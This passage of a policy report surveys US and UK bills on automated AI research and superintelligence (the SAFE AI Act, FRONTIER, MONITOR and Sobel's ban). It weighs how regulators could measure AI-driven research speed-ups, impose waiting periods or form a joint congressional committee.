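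| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Growth in capabilities and human oversight | Internal or external deployment | Officials test models and may set limits for companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Advanced AI models | Release | Developers obtain approval first | Introduced in the Senate |
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (Sobel, UK) | Superintelligence | Developing, deploying or operating it | Everyone refrains | Introduced 8 September; ministers oppose it |

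The American bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before a new Congress convenes in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Tracking how much of the research AI does

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people signed it, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of capability. Someone could support developing the tools to slow down without believing it was time to use them.

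George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, presented their bill as a direct response, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office. The bill would give officials some of the information they would need for an international effort or for slowing companies down, but it would not create such an effort or any power to slow companies.

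The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track trends in AI's ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system. The bill uses the term "self-improving" only in its title. NIST, which houses the government's AI testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would also test for this capability whenever it evaluated an advanced model before release. On request, the developer would have to disclose how far it had used AI to develop that model. This could include figures the company already keeps, an estimate of how much work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate.

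The disclosure rule would cover more than the model a company wants to release. If a company used a secret model to build its next product, the disclosure would have to include the secret model's share of the work. The bill forbids NIST to make testing agreements without these terms, but it does not require any developer to sign one, so a company could avoid the rule by declining. The bill could also discourage a few companies from signing.

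Whitesides argued that when machines train machines, "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast", and that Washington was "essentially flying blind". His office cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, which no federal agency had foreseen, but figures on the share of research done by AI would not have revealed that attack.

### Tests, audits and licences

Other members wanted broader testing of AI. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for federal testing in a letter dated 5 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident. A senator's letter can pressure officials but can't require companies to do anything.

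Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a testing bill in 2025. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would require officials to draw up a plan for overseeing advanced AI, based on the results of a federal testing programme. The plan would cover "self-replication capabilities" and "automated AI development capabilities" as separate items, a distinction that senators had not drawn in the 2023 hearings. It would also recommend standards, certification and licensing. Officials would therefore study automated research along with other capabilities, and any limit on it would have to come later.

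Jay Obernolte, who chaired the 2024 House task force, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with a group that included Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the text came from one part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required it to hire a licensed outside auditor, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

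In its summary of the longer draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the defined terms, which include "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" but no term for self-improvement or automated research. Under such a law, an auditor could treat automated research as a source of catastrophic risk, and a company could reply that the law did not mention it. Two years after the task force's report, its chairman's main AI bill still addressed the subject only indirectly.

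Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. The revised bill would not override stricter state laws and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Requiring approval for release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model in its own research.

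### Powers to limit or ban

The SAFE AI Act would cover those unreleased models by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. This would close in the United States the gap that the Commons business committee had identified in Britain. CAISI could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and they call this the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly.

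The draft would allow CAISI to set these limits but not require it to. Congress would thus leave the hardest decision, how fast is too fast, to officials whom a president can pressure or replace. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost at once, but most other measures would begin after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. This delay is another weakness. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the old rate. At that pace, companies would make as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in roughly three years. The AI Futures Project expects fully automated research before July 2028.

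Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, with criminal penalties for violations. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported the plan from CNBC the day before Kokotajlo testified to the Senate. Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

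The effect of a ban like Khanna's depends heavily on how it defines "self-improving". If the term covers any use of AI to build AI, the ban would criminalize ordinary work at the leading companies, which already do this. If it covers only research without any human involvement, the ban would apply to nobody today, and a company could comply by keeping one employee to approve whatever its AI systems proposed. A workable definition would have to fall between the two, for example by specifying which decisions people must make and what they must understand before making them. The SAFE draft's phrase "meaningful human oversight" suggests a definition of this kind, but officials would have to decide what makes oversight meaningful.

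### The British bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the Commons on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to propose legislation in a short speech. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two Houses, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement.

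The campaign group ControlAI published the letter, whose signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but bills of this kind seldom become law without ministers' support.

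On the day of the letter, one signatory, Lord Goldsmith, also asked the government in a written question what discussions ministers were holding with other countries about regulating superintelligent AI. Lord Wood replied on 28 September that Britain regulated most AI "at the point of use" and that AISI shared information with its foreign counterparts. He added that Britain chaired an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not mention superintelligence or any talks about regulating it. Two months later Burnham announced that he would seek an agreement on AI safety through the G20, which met part of the signatories' second request.

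Sobel's bill covers the product of self-improvement, while Khanna's covers the process, so they could work at different stages. Officials can test whether a finished system is superintelligent, but by then someone has already broken the law and the system may already be dangerous. To stop development beforehand, they would need to know which training run would produce such a system. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need a second rule based on earlier signs. The extent of automated research is an obvious candidate, but officials would again face the problem of measuring it.

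### How could an outsider measure the speed-up?

The speed-up from AI is a company's rate of progress divided by the rate it would achieve if AI did none of the research. An outsider with enough access can estimate the company's actual rate, but nobody can observe the rate without AI, because no company runs a parallel research effort that is identical except for the AI.

Companies already publish related figures, but the figures measure different things. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its models write more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, up from a few per cent in early 2025. It also cites OpenAI's figure that the number of agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months.

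Neither of these figures translates directly into a speed-up. Suppose coding used to take 30% of a research project's time, AI now does 80% of the coding instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The project now takes 76% of its old time, a speed-up of 1.3 times. If coding used to take 60% of the time, the speed-up would be 1.9 times. The OpenAI figure is even harder to interpret because it counts work attempted. A researcher who has ten agents try the same idea for a day and keeps the best result has used ten agent workdays to get one result.

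The Whitesides–Harrigan bill would mostly collect numbers like these. NIST could ask for a metric that a company keeps "in the ordinary course of business". That makes compliance easy, but Anthropic could send a percentage and OpenAI a count of workdays. Officials could follow each company over time if its method stayed the same, but they could not easily compare companies. Estimates of work done without human review would also be hard to compare, since "review" could mean checking every line of code or glancing at a summary. NIST could also ask for the method, and this may be the bill's most useful provision because it would show officials what each company had counted.

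A regulator could use test scores instead, as METR did at Anthropic. Even though METR's staff saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, their analyses still put progress at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. If CAISI used the SAFE draft's powers to cap progress at 1.5 times that rate, Anthropic could easily dispute a finding that it had broken the limit.

Government evaluators inside the companies could still help, because they could read material the public cannot and watch how researchers work. They might also be more independent than METR, which Salvaggio describes as having close ties to the industry it monitors. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and government evaluators would have the same problem as private auditors.

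The most direct way to estimate how much AI speeds up research, which no one can observe directly, would be for a company to give similar research tasks to teams with and without its latest model and time them. This experiment would cost money and delay some projects, and it might miss gains that appear only when a whole laboratory reorganises around AI. The Whitesides–Harrigan bill would instead test whether a model can do research by itself, which is little evidence of how much faster it makes the people who work with it.

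The SAFE draft's power to limit inputs looks easier to enforce than its power to limit growth in capabilities, because officials can count chips more reliably than they can measure progress. Kokotajlo's proposed limit on computing power for research would be a limit on inputs.

### A waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei suggested another way to avoid the measurement problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, one of which is a compulsory wait before a company may use a new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days and reports that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

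The wait would slow progress more the faster a company builds its models. If each model took six months and work on the next could not start until the wait was over, a 14-day wait would cut the pace by about 7%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it by a quarter to a third. If research sped up until each model took 30 days, the 14-day wait would cut the pace by about a third, and the longer one by two-thirds to three-quarters. These figures are upper limits because older models and human researchers could keep working during the wait. In Ord's terms, the rule would set a minimum generation time, so progress could not reach infinity in a finite period.

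An inspector would need to know when the company finished each model and when staff first used it for research, and would not have to estimate any speed-up. But the law would have to define what counts as a new model, because a company that improved its model a little every week could argue that it never had a new one.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait also seems too short for its purpose. Jack Clark, Amodei's colleague, told Congress in 2025 that checking a model for hidden behaviour would probably take a month. The proposed legal wait would allow time for that check.

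### Objections, and the sponsors' replies

The longer draft behind the FRONTIER Act ran to 269 pages and drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Franklin responded to concerns about cost by saying that the FRONTIER Act would regulate only the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford an auditor. However, a revenue threshold might miss a small laboratory with automated researchers that became dangerous before it earned much.

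The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would limit the pace of AI development, while what the article calls a pragmatic alliance of members from both parties would strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption. Obernolte said his bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", and Don Beyer said the SAFE AI Act would help bring about "an age of responsible AI innovation". Neither man estimated how much his bill would slow American companies or how much China might gain.

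The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* gives supporters of fast development a reason to accept some regulation. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but considers it much less certain how far this will accelerate AI or what dangers it will bring. It still favours some preparation, partly because disruption could provoke a political backlash and badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. This argument supports monitoring more strongly than it supports limits, since monitoring does little harm if the danger proves small.

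The objection about definitions is harder to answer. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. When engineers use one model to help train another, no single system has improved itself. Ginns and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by counting changes that a system makes to its successor as well as to itself. Their definition requires the system to suggest, carry out, assess and adopt each change with no human taking part. An inspector could check for each of these four steps, but a law built on the definition would not apply while people still did any one of them.

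Sponsors have mostly responded by leaving the details to officials. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs said the SAFE AI Act "is built to adapt as the technology changes". Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, promised companies "clear rules". These aims are in tension because it is hard for a company to plan around rules that officials can keep changing. Harrigan defended his own, weaker bill more convincingly, saying the government needs to understand AI's role in building AI "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". An imprecise definition does little harm in a law that only gathers information, and that information could help Congress write a better definition.

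### A joint select committee

No congressional committee has clear responsibility for automated AI research. Since 2023 the subject has come up before committees on the judiciary, competition with China and homeland security. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, proposes a single committee with members from both chambers. The Center considers the threat from automated AI research "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively".

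Such a committee could hear evidence once for both chambers and hire staff who understood it. If Congress gave it subpoena power, it could also question companies about figures that NIST could otherwise only ask them to provide voluntarily. A committee created to study automated research would have to reach some view on it, whereas the 2024 House task force was free to leave the subject out of its report.

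The main doubt is whether the committee could start quickly, since party leaders would first have to agree on its members and powers. An urgent deadline also does not guarantee that members will agree. In 2011 Congress created a joint select committee to reduce the federal deficit, gave it about three and a half months and promised a vote on whatever it recommended, but its members could not agree on any recommendations.
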